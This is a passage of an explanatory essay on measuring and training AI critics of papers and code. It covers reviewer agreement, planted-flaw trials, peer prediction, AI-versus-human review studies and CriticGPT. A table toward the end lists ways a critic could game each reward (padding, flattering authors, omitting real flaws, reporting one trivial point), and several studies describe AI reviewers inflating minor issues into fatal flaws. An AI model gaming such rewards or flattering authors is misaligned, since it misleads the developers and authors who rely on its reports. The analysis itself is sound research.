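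The funder with the lowest intraclass correlation also had the smallest average gap between its reviewers' scores. Its applications scored so close together that even small disagreements between reviewers outweighed the differences in quality, as in the second column above.

### Flaws that most reviewers miss

The planted-error trials mentioned earlier measured how many flaws reviewers find, which agreement between reviewers doesn't measure. Two of the trials, both at medical journals, also show how reviewers' verdicts relate to the flaws they find.

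Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) asked 420 reviewers to assess an altered version of a paper that a journal had already accepted. Reviewers found two of its eight weaknesses on average. According to *The Peer Review Process*, none of the 221 who replied found more than five. The trial also tested hiding the authors' names and making reviewers sign their reports. Neither changed how many weaknesses reviewers found, but those who did not know who the authors were had about half the odds of recommending rejection. Changing an AI critic's prompt similarly shifts its verdicts without changing how many weaknesses it finds.

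In a trial reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent each of 607 BMJ reviewers three papers, all with nine major and five minor errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 major errors in the first paper and did little better on the second and third, at 2.71 and 3.0. Between 418 and 522 reviewers took part for each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*.

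Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, an unfair way of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper identified it, compared with under 40% of those who did not. A rejection is therefore some evidence that the reviewer found an error, but many reviewers who correctly rejected these papers still missed even this one. A critic trained only on the verdicts would get no information about whether a reviewer had found it.

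Schroter and colleagues gave some reviewers a short training course, and the benefit was small. According to ASAPbio, a group that promotes reform of scientific publishing, an earlier analysis from the same research programme showed that trained reviewers found more major errors at first, but the advantage had faded six months later. They had also become more likely to recommend rejection. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, pooled ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

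These misses do harm when a developer uses a human review as the answer key. Suppose a paper has nine major errors and the human reviewer found three of them. A critic reports those three and three more of the nine. The additional three count as false alarms, so the critic's measured precision is 50% when its true precision is 100%. Training on that key would teach the critic to stop reporting half of the real errors it finds.

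### Strict scores, inflated nitpicks and harsh tone

Some reviewers mark everything low. Cortes and Lawrence estimated how much this matters from about 6,000 scores that reviewers gave to NeurIPS submissions in 2014. They treated the score that reviewer *j* gives to paper *i* as a sum,

*y*ᵢⱼ = *f*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼ,

where *f*ᵢ is the part of the judgement that all reviewers share, *b*ⱼ is the reviewer's constant strictness or leniency, and *ε*ᵢⱼ is that reviewer's own opinion of that paper. The variances of the three terms were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Constant strictness thus accounted for about 9% of the variation, and nearly half came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. "Opinion" is a loose word here, because this term also includes any flaw that only one reviewer noticed.

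Hesselberg and colleagues found that strictness mattered even less in grant review. Removing each reviewer's habitual leniency or harshness from the scores reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%.

A reviewer can also treat a minor point as a serious one. An average score may not reveal this, because the effect depends on which minor points a work happens to have. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and found no agreement about the applications' quality or about how a given number of strengths and weaknesses should translate into a score. Each reviewer was self-consistent, as one of the researchers explained in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018). In two of the 2021 NeurIPS cases, the committees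 disagreed even about whether a flaw was "fatal". These results show that people weigh the same flaws differently, and some evidently give minor flaws far more weight than others do, but the results do not show that people generally inflate minor flaws.

In "Brilliant but Cruel" (1983), the psychologist Teresa Amabile reported two experiments on how a harsh review affects readers' impressions of the reviewer. She edited book reviews from the *New York Times* to make them positive or negative, and participants judged the negative reviewers to be more intelligent, according to *The cruelty incentive* (2023), a blog post on the research. Reviewers who seem more intelligent may not be better judges, though. In *A Festschrift for Teresa Amabile*, Justin Berg offers initial evidence that optimistic judges may evaluate creative ideas more accurately.

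Amabile's result is a reason to suspect that a reward model will learn to favor harsh critiques when raters cannot check the claims in them. But the result comes from book reviews and may not apply to bug reports, where a rater who can run the code has less need to judge by tone. Authors who rate critiques of their own work may even prefer praise.

### What comparisons and corrections can repair

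The three biases affect a reward model differently. Take two critiques of the same program, with made-up scores out of ten. Critique X describes the one real bug in plain terms. Critique Y misses the bug and presents three nitpicks as serious flaws in a scathing tone. One rater is strict and the other is lenient:

| | Strict rater | Lenient rater |
|---|---|---|
| Critique X | 4 | 7 |
| Critique Y, on substance alone | 2 | 5 |
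| Critique Y, with extra credit for its nitpicks and tone | 4.5 | 7.5 |

Suppose first that both raters judge on substance. If the strict rater scores only X and gives it a 4, and the lenient rater scores only Y and gives it a 5, the reward model learns that Y is better. These chance differences tend to cancel out over many critiques, unless strict raters mostly get one subject. In that case, the reward model learns that critiques on that subject are bad.

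Developers can avoid the problem by having each rater compare critiques of the same work. A rater's constant strictness affects both scores equally, so it doesn't change the difference between them, and both raters prefer X by two points. Using the same work also matters because a critique of a badly flawed program has more flaws to report and can look more impressive for that reason alone.

Asking raters to compare two critiques does not remove a bias that favours one of them. If raters give credit for nitpicks and a harsh tone, they can agree on the worse critique, and adding more raters with the same taste only makes the wrong label look more certain. Reinforcement learning on those labels then pushes the critic towards more nitpicks and a harsher tone.

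A comparison also always has a winner, so if the work is sound and both critiques contain only false alarms, the more plausible one wins and the critic learns from it. If the candidates include a critique that reports no flaws, raters can at least choose that one.

When developers need scores and not just comparisons, they can estimate each rater's strictness and adjust for it. Suppose Ana gives paper 1 a 5 and paper 2 a 4, while Ben gives papers 2 and 3 a 6 each. Paper 3's raw score is one point higher than paper 1's. But Ana scored paper 2, the only paper they both rated, two points lower than Ben did. If that gap is due only to her strictness, her scores should go up by two, which puts paper 1 ahead of paper 3, 7 to 6.

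That correction is much too large if Ana and Ben resemble the NeurIPS reviewers, because most of the gap between two such reviewers' scores on one paper reflects different opinions of that paper. Using Cortes and Lawrence's variances, the share of the gap due to constant strictness is estimated at 0.24 / (0.24 + 1.27), or 16%. Ana's scores should therefore rise by about 0.3, and paper 3 stays ahead. If the average gap were the same over four shared papers, the share would be 43%. Raters need to have many papers in common for this correction, since otherwise it is hard to tell a strict reviewer from one who happened to get weak papers.

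### When only one reviewer sees a flaw

Most of the disagreement remains after these repairs, and some of it is useful. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers of the disputed 2021 papers why the committees had differed. In 48% of responses, they said the paper was borderline and the committees had not really disagreed. In other cases, the committees differed over how much a contribution or a limitation mattered. But sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof, a methodological flaw or close earlier work that the other had missed. The conference rejected four papers for a fatal flaw even though one committee had accepted them.

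A developer who treats disagreement as error would discard correct criticisms that only one reviewer made. Suppose a paper has nine major errors and each reviewer independently finds three at random, about the rate in Schroter and colleagues' trial. Two reviewers would then have only one correct criticism in common on average. Rewarding a critic for matching another reviewer would penalize two of every three correct criticisms.

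Majority voting has the same problem. With three such reviewers, at least one finds any given error 70% of the time, but two or more find it only 26% of the time. Overlap is higher in practice because some errors are easier to spot than others, but it can still be very low. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports an overlap of about 3% for pairs of human reviewers. Counting every criticism that anyone raises would keep the real flaws but also let in every false alarm, so someone still has to check each criticism.

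Having reviewers talk until they agree doesn't help much either. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement among grant reviewers with Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.08 for individual reviewers. After discussion, it rose to 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between panels that had discussed the same applications. Labels from one panel would therefore look fairly reliable to a developer who had no other panel's labels to compare them with.

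Cortes and Lawrence point out that if a conference accepted papers according to how many references they have, its committees would agree perfectly but their decisions would be worthless. They also compared the 2014 scores with later citations, a crude measure of a paper's worth. They found no significant correlation among accepted papers but a correlation of 0.22 among rejected ones, so the scores carried some information about which papers were weak.

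### Peer prediction

Peer prediction scores raters' reports when nobody knows the right answer. The scorer uses one rater's report to predict what a second rater will report, and rewards the first rater according to how accurate the prediction is. Unlike a plain reward for agreement, this can favour a correct criticism that the second rater will probably miss.

Suppose two reviewers, Ana and Ben, each spot a certain flaw in 40% of the works that have it, independently of each other, and never see it where it is absent. When Ana spots the flaw, there is a 40% chance that Ben reports it too. If her reward depends on agreeing with Ben, she does better to keep quiet, because she then agrees with him 60% of the time.

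Under peer prediction, the scorer works out Ben's likely report from Ana's. If she reports the flaw, the predicted chance that Ben reports it is 40%. If she does not, it is 2.5%, since few of the remaining works have the flaw and Ben misses most of those. Her penalty is the squared difference between the prediction and what Ben does, counted as 1 if he reports the flaw and 0 if he does not. For example, if she reports it and Ben does not, the penalty is 0.4² = 0.16. On average it comes to:

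| | Ana reports the flaw | Ana reports no flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Ana saw the flaw | 0.240 | 0.381 |
| Ana saw no flaw | 0.165 | 0.024 |

Whatever Ana saw, the honest report has the lower penalty, provided Ben is honest too and the scorer knows how often the flaw occurs and how often reviewers spot it.

The method breaks down if everyone stops reporting flaws, because approving everything brings a lower penalty than checking. Ana's penalty is then 0.025², or about 0.0006, on every work, compared with an average of 0.033 when both are honest.

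A variant of the method removes this incentive by scoring raters on how often their verdicts match on the same work minus how often they match on different works, similar to kappa. Raters who approve everything match 100% of the time in both cases, so they score zero. Honest raters in the example match 95.2% of the time on the same work and 92.3% on different works, so they score 2.9 points.

Even this variant rewards a shared bias. Suppose half the works are clumsily written, and both raters call only those works flawed, without checking anything else. They agree on every shared work and on 50% of pairs of different works, so they score 50 points. Raters who all credit a harsh tone would gain points in the same way, because one rater's liking for a harsh critique predicts the next rater's. But an expert who reports a flaw that no other rater can see scores lower than one who stays silent.

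The risk is greater when the raters are language models. The models in Mahmud's test mostly repeated their wrong verdicts when asked again, and peer prediction between copies of one model would reward those mistakes as well as the correct verdicts. To find a shared bias, a developer needs some works whose flaws are known independently of the raters, such as programs with a failing test or papers with a planted error.

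## Measuring the quality of a single criticism

Checking whether a criticism is true requires comparing it with the work it criticizes. Many evaluations of AI reviewers instead measure only whether the review's score or verdict matches the one human reviewers gave.

As with code, a critic can reach the right verdict on a paper for bad reasons. Jin (2026), in *What Makes a Good AI Review?*, describes a paper that a conference rejected over three flaws in its content. Three AI review systems, all running on Claude Opus, also rejected it. One found all three flaws, but another found none of them and complained only about notation.

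Most of the systems that Jin tested did not state a verdict, so Jin had to infer one from the tone of the review. When one system ran on GPT-4o instead of Claude Opus, its accuracy on accepted papers rose by 46 to 96 percentage points, depending on who inferred the verdicts and by what rules. Even when a model states a decision, its criticisms may not support that decision. In *Beyond Final Decisions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models write a summary, a critique and suggestions before deciding. Each text usually fitted the one before it, but together they did not consistently support the final decision.

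Comparing the wording of an AI review with that of a human review is also a poor way to measure its quality. Phan and colleagues cite a test of BERTScore, a common measure of textual similarity. Replacing the human reference reviews with reviews of a different paper lowered the score by only 1.8 to 2.6 points.

An individual criticism is a more useful unit because a person can check it against the work, and authors revise their papers in response to it.

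### Correct, significant and well supported

In a study from May 2026, Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Each scientist rated criticisms of papers in their own subfield. Some criticisms came from the journals' published first-round reviews, and the rest came from three AI reviewers, which ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The AI reviewers read the same early manuscripts as the human reviewers and could also open supplementary files, run code and search the web. Kim and colleagues blocked the publishers' sites so the models could not look up the published papers or their reviews.

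The scientists answered up to three questions about each criticism:

1. **Is it correct?** They marked a criticism correct only if every aspect of its main point was right and clearly stated. Any slight doubt made it "not correct".
2. **Is it significant?** They rated each correct criticism as significant (insightful and helpful for improving the paper), marginally significant (such as a typo worth mentioning) or not significant (so minor that the reviewer should have left it out).
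3. **Is the evidence sufficient?** They answered this only for correct criticisms that were at least marginally significant.

A criticism with the best answer to all three questions is *fully positive*. A false alarm fails the first question, and a nitpick fails the second. Criticisms that are too unclear also fail the first question, so "not correct" is a slightly wider category than "false alarm".

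In one example, GPT-5.2 reviewed a particle physics paper from CERN and objected that outsiders could not reproduce the result, because the paper did not provide the fixed parameters of its fit or a machine-readable version of its statistical model. The scientist who rated this criticism agreed that these were missing, but called it irrelevant to this paper because CERN keeps such information internally and does not expect authors to publish it.

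By these criteria, the criticism is correct, because the information is missing, but it is not significant. The third question does not arise, even though GPT-5.2 had quoted the relevant passage. The criticism is a nitpick, and it is also a manufactured objection because GPT-5.2 said that the omission made reproduction "infeasible even in principle". A rater who did not know CERN's practices might well have called the criticism significant.

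One criticism by Claude Opus 4.5 fails on the first question. The model complained that a paper on air quality had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, which underestimate fine-particle pollution in China. The paper contained an equation for that correction and several lines explaining it.

### How the AI reviewers compared with the human ones

For each paper, the scientists also picked the best and the worst human reviewer. The results below are averages across papers:

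| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0 to 2) | Sufficient evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

All three models were wrong more often than the top-rated human, but their correct criticisms tended to matter more. GPT-5.2 had a clearly higher share of fully positive criticisms than the top-rated human. The other two models' leads were small enough to be due to chance.

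The comparison is not quite even. The scientists chose the top-rated human after rating the criticisms, so the models had to compete with the best of up to three reviewers. On the other hand, Kim and colleagues limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper and told them to put the most serious first. Human reviews averaged nearly nine criticisms, and reviewers who add a few small corrections to help the author lower their share of significant ones. The AI reviewers also had to give quotations as evidence, which probably helped them on the third question.

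A share also doesn't measure how much useful criticism an author receives. Top-rated humans received 544 fully positive ratings in total and GPT-5.2 received 259, because the humans wrote many more criticisms. This may be why the scientists were less impressed by whole AI reviews. They judged GPT-5.2's review to be at least as good as the top-rated human's on 48.6% of papers, while the other two models' reviews met that standard on about 30%.

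The scientists' written comments explain some of the failures. Kim and colleagues sorted 260 comments about weaknesses into 16 categories. The largest category, with 54 comments, covered criticisms that ignored what is normal in the field, as in the CERN example. Another 46 objected to demands too harsh or out of scope, and 37 concerned claims that something was missing when the paper contained it. So the most common complaint was about severity, not invented flaws, and Kim and colleagues describe it as an overly critical stance on minor issues.

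This is compatible with the high significance scores, because an average can be high while a minority of criticisms are badly inflated. The scientists also praised the AI reviewers, most often for checking statistics (45 comments) and reading the submitted code (28). One scientist said they rarely read code themselves because it takes so long.

### Criticisms that no human raised

About 26% of the AI criticisms had no counterpart in any human review of the same paper. The scientists rated 81.8% of these correct, nearly the same as the 84.4% for AI criticisms that a human had also made. The criticisms without a human counterpart were somewhat less likely to be highly significant (57.6% against 63.5%).

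If the human reviews were the answer key, about a fifth of what the AI reviewers wrote would be correct but marked wrong. The share is uncertain because GPT-5.4 did the matching and the 95% confidence interval for the 26% runs from 16% to 35%.

AI reviewers also made the same criticisms as one another far more often than humans did. Kim and colleagues compared every pair of criticisms from two different reviewers of the same paper. Both criticisms made the same point about the same thing in about 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers and 3% of pairs from two humans.

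Part of that gap comes from review length. If two reviewers write ten criticisms each and share three, 3 of the 100 possible pairs match (3%), but if they write four each and share three, 3 of 16 match (19%). After adjusting for average length, an AI criticism was still roughly three times as likely to have a match in another AI review as a human criticism was in another human review. Two AI reviewers may therefore share blind spots, which makes their agreement weaker confirmation than it looks.

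### How far the scientists agreed

A second scientist independently rated 908 of the criticisms. Kim and colleagues report agreement in three ways, including kappa, which corrects for chance, and Gwet's AC1, a different correction that stays high when nearly all the labels are the same:

| Question | Criticisms rated twice | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct? | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
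| Significant? | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Sufficient evidence? | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

Kim and colleagues prefer AC1 and describe agreement on correctness as almost perfect. But the labels for incorrect criticisms, which a developer needs for training, are much less reliable.

When one scientist called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only 36% of the time. The scientists rated significance only for correct criticisms, so both called 743 of the 908 correct. They agreed on about 779 in total, which leaves only 36 that both called incorrect and 129 on which they disagreed. The rule that any slight doubt counts as "not correct" probably caused some of these disagreements. Still, a critic penalised on one scientist's judgment would often lose reward for a criticism that another expert would accept.

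The scientists agreed least often about significance, which is the question that separates a nitpick from a criticism worth making.

### PeerReview Bench

The scientists spent about nine and a half minutes per criticism, which is far too slow for training. Kim and colleagues therefore built PeerReview Bench, in which a language model answers the same three questions about criticisms of 78 papers. A critic's precision is the share of its criticisms that the model judges fully positive. To measure recall, the benchmark takes the human criticisms that both scientists rated fully positive and calculates the share that the critic also makes.

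To test the method, Kim and colleagues had models rate the 908 criticisms that two scientists had already rated. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the scientists on correctness 87.9% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with each other. However, a judge that called every criticism correct would have agreed with the average scientist about 89% of the time, so high agreement does not show that the model can recognise an incorrect criticism.

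The benchmark's results also suggest that the automatic judge is too generous. It rated 88.9% of GPT-5.2's criticisms fully positive, while the scientists rated 60.0% that way. For Claude Opus 4.5, the judge's share was 75.5% and the scientists' was 53.1%, but for Gemini 3.0 Pro the two were nearly the same. The benchmark used newly written reviews and slightly fewer papers, but this seems unlikely to explain such large and uneven differences. Kim and colleagues list leniency towards technically detailed criticisms among the judge's failures. A critic trained with this judge might learn to add technical detail whether or not its criticisms were true.

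Models differed in their balance of precision and recall. GPT-5.4 had a precision of 93.8% but a recall of 26.6%, while Gemini 3.0 Pro had a precision of 53.4% and a recall of 37.7%. When Kim and colleagues allowed GPT-5.4 up to fifteen criticisms instead of five, its recall rose to 42.3% and its precision did not fall.

### A study in which the AI made fewer errors

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, October 2026) compared reviews by Claude Opus 4.8 with 134 reviews by well-paid human experts, checking the claims in each review against the manuscript. The AI reviews had about a third the rate of incorrect claims that the human reviews had, and they cited no fabricated sources. This differs from the earlier study, in which GPT-5.2 was wrong nearly twice as often as the top-rated human.

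The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this:

| | Kim and colleagues | King and Worthington |
|---|---|---|
| AI reviewers | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Papers | 82 papers in the natural and health sciences, most with supplementary files and code | 124 drafts by university faculty; the human reviewers could also consult supplementary files, but the AI could not |
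| Human reviewers | Journal reviewers, up to three per paper | Paid experts, usually one per paper |
| Instructions to the AI | Up to five criticisms, most serious first, with quotations | The human reviewers' own guidelines, or a custom prompt with web search |
| Judges | Scientists in the paper's subfield, rating each criticism | GPT-5.5 and three former journal editors, comparing whole reviews, plus the check of claims |

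The choice of human reviewers could matter a good deal. GPT-5.2's error rate was 13.8%, higher than the top-rated human's 7.7% but lower than the lowest-rated human's 20.9%. King and Worthington had only one reviewer for most papers, so they could not pick the best of three. But their reviewers were probably good, since 88% of the authors who answered a survey rated the quality of their review as high or very high. And even compared with the lowest-rated human's, GPT-5.2's error rate was about two thirds as high, not one third.

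The reading task was also easier in one respect, because Claude Opus 4.8 had only the manuscript to read. Kim and colleagues think their AI reviewers lost track of material spread over many files and so wrongly reported that information was missing.

The two studies may also count different things as incorrect. Checking a claim against the manuscript exposes a misreading but may miss a mistaken belief about the field, while the scientists in the earlier study could catch both.

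Finally, Claude Opus 4.8 is a newer model and may make fewer mistakes. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so how much each contributed is unclear.

King and Worthington also report that GPT-5.5, comparing each pair of AI and human reviews in both orders, ranked the AI review higher in 87% to 100% of pairs, overall and in every area of reviewing. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports that the result held when GPT-5.5 could also read the manuscript. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, notes that the former editors chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements, without knowing that an AI had written one review in each pair. The AI reviews still did better than human reviews of similar length and human reviews rewritten in an AI style.

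Erz (2026) collects objections to this part of the study in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*. The papers were almost all quantitative, a language model had devised the areas for comparison, and the editors may not have been experts in the papers' subjects. An editor without that expertise can tell whether a review is thorough and clear, but would probably have missed the problem with the CERN criticism.

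Newer models can still misjudge how serious a flaw is. In November 2026, a website used Claude Opus 5.5 to report 872 "major errors" in published astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) describes how the astrophysicist Paul Torrey checked a few of them. The first alleged error was a paper's claim that its simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the claim was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and he found that the AI's correction relied on a calibration that the field generally avoids. He chose papers he already knew, so his findings can't be used to estimate how many of the other reports are wrong.

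### Counting valid flaws and weighing them

Phan and colleagues' benchmark, PRISM, collects the flaws reported in every human and AI review of a paper, and a language model checks each one against the manuscript. Valid flaws go into a shared pool, labelled critical or minor. A reviewer's recall is the share of the pool that its review contains, and PRISM reports hallucinated flaws separately. A valid flaw enters the pool even if only one reviewer reported it, so a critic gets credit for a real flaw that everyone else missed.

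The accuracy of the pool depends on the model that checks it. If that model accepts a plausible false alarm, the critic that invented it gets credit and every other reviewer appears to have missed a flaw.

PRISM also scores whether a review puts its critical flaws first. A critical flaw is worth 2 points and a minor one 1, and the score divides each by log₂(*p* + 1), where *p* is the flaw's position in the review. A review with valid flaws in the order minor, critical, minor, critical earns

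1/log₂2 + 2/log₂3 + 1/log₂4 + 2/log₂5 ≈ 3.62.

The review would earn about 4.19 if it listed both critical flaws first, so its final score is 3.62 / 4.19, or 0.86. This score measures only order, so a review that reports only a single typo gets a perfect score.

Jin's method matches the criticisms in an AI review with those in the official reviews and compares how seriously each side took them. In one case, an official reviewer noted that a paper's main measure "lacks formal validation of its estimator", a moderate point that the authors later resolved. An AI reviewer called the same problem fatal. A test that counted only matching topics would give the AI full credit.

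Jin calls a criticism *decisive* if the critic treats it as a reason to reject the paper. The six systems Jin tested marked between 10% and 55% of their criticisms of accepted papers as decisive, even though the official process had found no reason to reject those papers. One system running on Claude Opus marked 49% of its criticisms of accepted papers and 52% of its criticisms of rejected papers as decisive, so its severity ratings were almost useless for identifying which papers had serious problems.

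The system with the lowest rate, 10%, looks better calibrated than it is, partly because it listed many minor criticisms. Among its three most severe criticisms per paper, the rate was 28%. A critic can lower its overall rate by adding minor criticisms while staying just as alarmist about the points readers will notice first.

These figures are approximate because Jin inferred most of the severity ratings from the wording of the reviews, and because an accepted paper may still have a fatal flaw that the official reviewers missed. Between 42% and 83% of the AI criticisms of accepted papers had no match in the official reviews, and a separate audit suggested that many such criticisms are legitimate.

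### How ratings of whole reviews can be fooled

Medical journals have long used a simpler tool, the Review Quality Instrument. An editor answers eight questions about a review, each on a five-point scale. *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions* (Alahdab, Franco and colleagues) used it to compare 25 AI reviews with 10 human reviews of five submissions to the BMJ. The AI reviews scored higher on identifying strengths and weaknesses (4.12 against 2.70), on comments about writing and presentation (3.72 against 1.80) and on constructiveness (4.00 against 3.00). These are preliminary results from a single editor. The scores also apply to whole reviews, so a false alarm may barely lower the score of an otherwise thorough review.

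A randomised trial shows how easily such ratings can go wrong. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, took ten reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS 2022 and made a longer version of each without adding useful content. They repeated the summary in other sections, copied in the paper's abstract and wrote out the reviewer's multiple-choice answers. This raised the average length from 268 words to 755.

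They then randomly assigned 458 experienced reviewers to rate either the original or the padded version of one review. The raters had access to the paper but had not reviewed it themselves. On a seven-point scale, the padded reviews averaged 4.29 and the originals 3.73. Padding also raised the ratings on all four specific criteria, each on a five-point scale:

| Criterion | Increase from padding |
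|---|---|
| Covers everything required | 0.83 |
| Gives constructive feedback | 0.37 |
| Supports its judgements | 0.31 |
| Understands the paper | 0.25 |

Raters therefore still rewarded length when they were asked about separate qualities. Even the score for "supports its judgements", which sounds like a measure of evidence, rose when the evidence had not changed.

Goldberg and colleagues also found that authors prefer reviews that favour their papers. They compared authors' ratings of 418 pairs of reviews, with one review in each pair recommending acceptance and the other rejection. The paired reviews were similar in length, and other people had rated them about equally good. Authors rated the favourable review 1.4 points higher on average. Training a critic on authors' ratings would therefore strongly reward sycophancy.

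Ratings of whole reviews contain some information. Goldberg and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which reviewers assessed a made-up manuscript with known flaws. Editors' ratings of the reviews correlated somewhat with the number of flaws each reviewer found. But a critic in training can learn to pad its reviews much more easily than it can learn to find flaws.

### Which measures could serve as a reward

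A measure can be useful for comparing critics and still make a poor reward, because training gives the critic a reason to exploit its weaknesses. Most of the measures above have an easy shortcut:

| Measure used as the reward | How a critic could score well without better checking |
|---|---|
| Agreement with the human verdict | Always give the more common verdict |
| Overlap with human criticisms | Leave out real flaws that humans tend to miss |
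| Rating of the whole review | Add padding, or praise the work if its author is the rater |
| Recall of valid flaws | Report every possible flaw |
| Share of criticisms that are correct | Report one safe criticism, however trivial |
| Share of fully positive criticisms | Report only the one most certain serious flaw |
| Low rate of decisive criticisms on accepted papers | Add minor criticisms, or never call anything decisive |
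| Critical flaws listed first | Report a single flaw |

The best candidates for a training signal are measures of whether each criticism is true and how much it matters. A penalty for incorrect criticisms discourages the critic from reporting everything, but it needs to be combined with a reward for recall of serious flaws so that the critic doesn't report almost nothing. PRISM already produces the necessary counts, though Phan and colleagues designed it for evaluation, not training.

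Whoever checks the criticisms then becomes the weak point. A checking model that accepts nearly every criticism can agree with experts almost 90% of the time, so a developer should test it on criticisms known to be false and report how many it rejects. Even experts in the same field agreed on severity only about 60% of the time, so a reward that depended on fine distinctions between minor and serious flaws would mostly teach the critic one rater's preferences. It seems safer to reserve large rewards and penalties for clear cases.

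## Training critics on planted flaws and human ratings

Someone who plants a flaw in a work knows one true criticism of it in advance. A rater can then check a critique for that criticism without reviewing the whole work. OpenAI used planted flaws in 2022 to test whether a critic helps people, and in 2024 to train a critic. Other researchers have since built large collections of planted flaws.

### Learning from written critiques

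Saunders and colleagues' 2022 critic reviewed short summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. In one example, a model's summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the criticism was that the summary should have mentioned that the setting is a video game.

Saunders and colleagues collected their training data in three rounds and retrained the model after each. Contractors first wrote questions about texts and answered them. They then wrote critiques of the model's answers, starting with the most serious. Each critique had to be specific, deal with one issue and carry one of four severity labels, from "minor" to "critical". In the last round, the model wrote 8 to 16 critiques of each answer, and the contractors marked the helpful ones.

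In this training, the model learned to predict what the contractors had written, without any reward. The data included 15,277 critiques and 41,724 judgements of whether a critique was helpful. People found the model's critiques helpful more often than those of a general instruction-following model, but much less often than human ones. Imitation also limited the model, which was unlikely to write a criticism that none of the contractors would have written.

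The same model learned to answer questions, to estimate whether an answer had a flaw, and to write critiques. To compare these abilities, Saunders and colleagues had it write two answers to a question and chose between them in different ways:

- **Generation:** take one of the two at random.
- **Discrimination:** take the answer that the model thinks less likely to have a flaw.
- **Critique:** have the model criticise both answers and a person judge how serious each valid criticism is, then take the answer with the less serious one.

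If discrimination picks better answers than critique does, the model can detect flaws that it fails to explain. This happened with summaries, and larger models did not narrow the gap. Larger models were better at criticising their own answers, even though those answers had fewer obvious flaws. On artificial tasks with checkable answers, discrimination picked better answers to a logic puzzle, but critique did better on addition and reading comprehension.

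The gap on summaries does not prove that the model left out specific criticisms it could have made, because its estimate can also draw on cues that are not flaws, such as a writing style that is more common in poor answers. A critique has to name something that a person will accept as a flaw.

Judging the critiques was hard too. Contractors agreed on which of two was better only about 75% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Saunders and colleagues also could not rule out that people were accepting misleading criticisms of good answers. So they had some contractors write deliberately misleading summaries, each with a serious but subtle flaw, along with a criticism pointing out that flaw. This gave the researchers at least one criticism per summary that they could treat as correct.

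### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues made planted flaws the main source of training data for CriticGPT, their code critic. The procedure had six steps:

1. A contractor takes a program that ChatGPT wrote and edits a subtle bug into it.
2. The contractor describes the bug as if they had found it while reviewing the code.
3. They run an existing critic on the program three times and check that it misses the bug at least once.
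4. They compare four critiques of the program, three by models and one based on their own description. They rate each from 1 to 7 on several points, including whether it reports the planted bug, whether it misses other serious problems, whether it contains nitpicks or invented problems, and how good it is overall.
5. A reward model learns to predict the overall ratings.
6. Reinforcement learning trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

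The check in step 3 removes easy bugs. If the critic finds a bug with probability *q* on each independent attempt, the bug passes the check with probability 1 − *q*³. A bug that the critic finds 90% of the time passes in 27% of cases, and one that it finds half the time passes in 88%. Reinforcement learning needs some critiques of a program to be better than others, so the critic learns little from a bug that all of its critiques catch or that none of them catch. The check does not remove bugs that the critic never finds. Contractors did not always follow the rule, but McAleese and colleagues report that it made the bugs noticeably subtler, even for the research team.

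Contractors tended to rate the critique based on their own bug description higher than independent raters did, though they occasionally still preferred a model's critique. This bias may have trained the reward model to favour critiques that resemble a contractor's bug report, which seems fairly harmless as long as those reports are accurate.

### Why a known bug makes ratings more reliable

When a bug has been planted, raters can compare each critique with a description of a real problem. Otherwise, they have to work out whether each obscure claim is true and whether all the critiques have missed something. Raters who cannot do this may judge the critiques by their style instead.

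McAleese and colleagues found that contractors agreed most on whether a critique reported the known bug, and less on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall when the code came from ordinary use and had no bug description, but agreed considerably more when the code had a planted bug and a description of it.

McAleese and colleagues also trained critics only on ratings of critiques of unmodified code. These critics did far worse on both planted and naturally occurring bugs. The researchers suspect that less consistent ratings produced a worse reward model. These critics may also have seen fewer bugs in training, because much of the unmodified code had no serious bug. The experiment does not separate the two explanations. The results were also judged by GPT-4 rather than by people.

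After training with planted bugs, CriticGPT had higher precision and recall on naturally occurring bugs than a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount of training. Objecting more readily would normally raise recall but lower precision, so the training did more than lower the critic's threshold for objecting. McAleese and colleagues roughly estimated that matching CriticGPT on planted bugs by using a larger model alone would take about 30 times as much computing power in the initial training.

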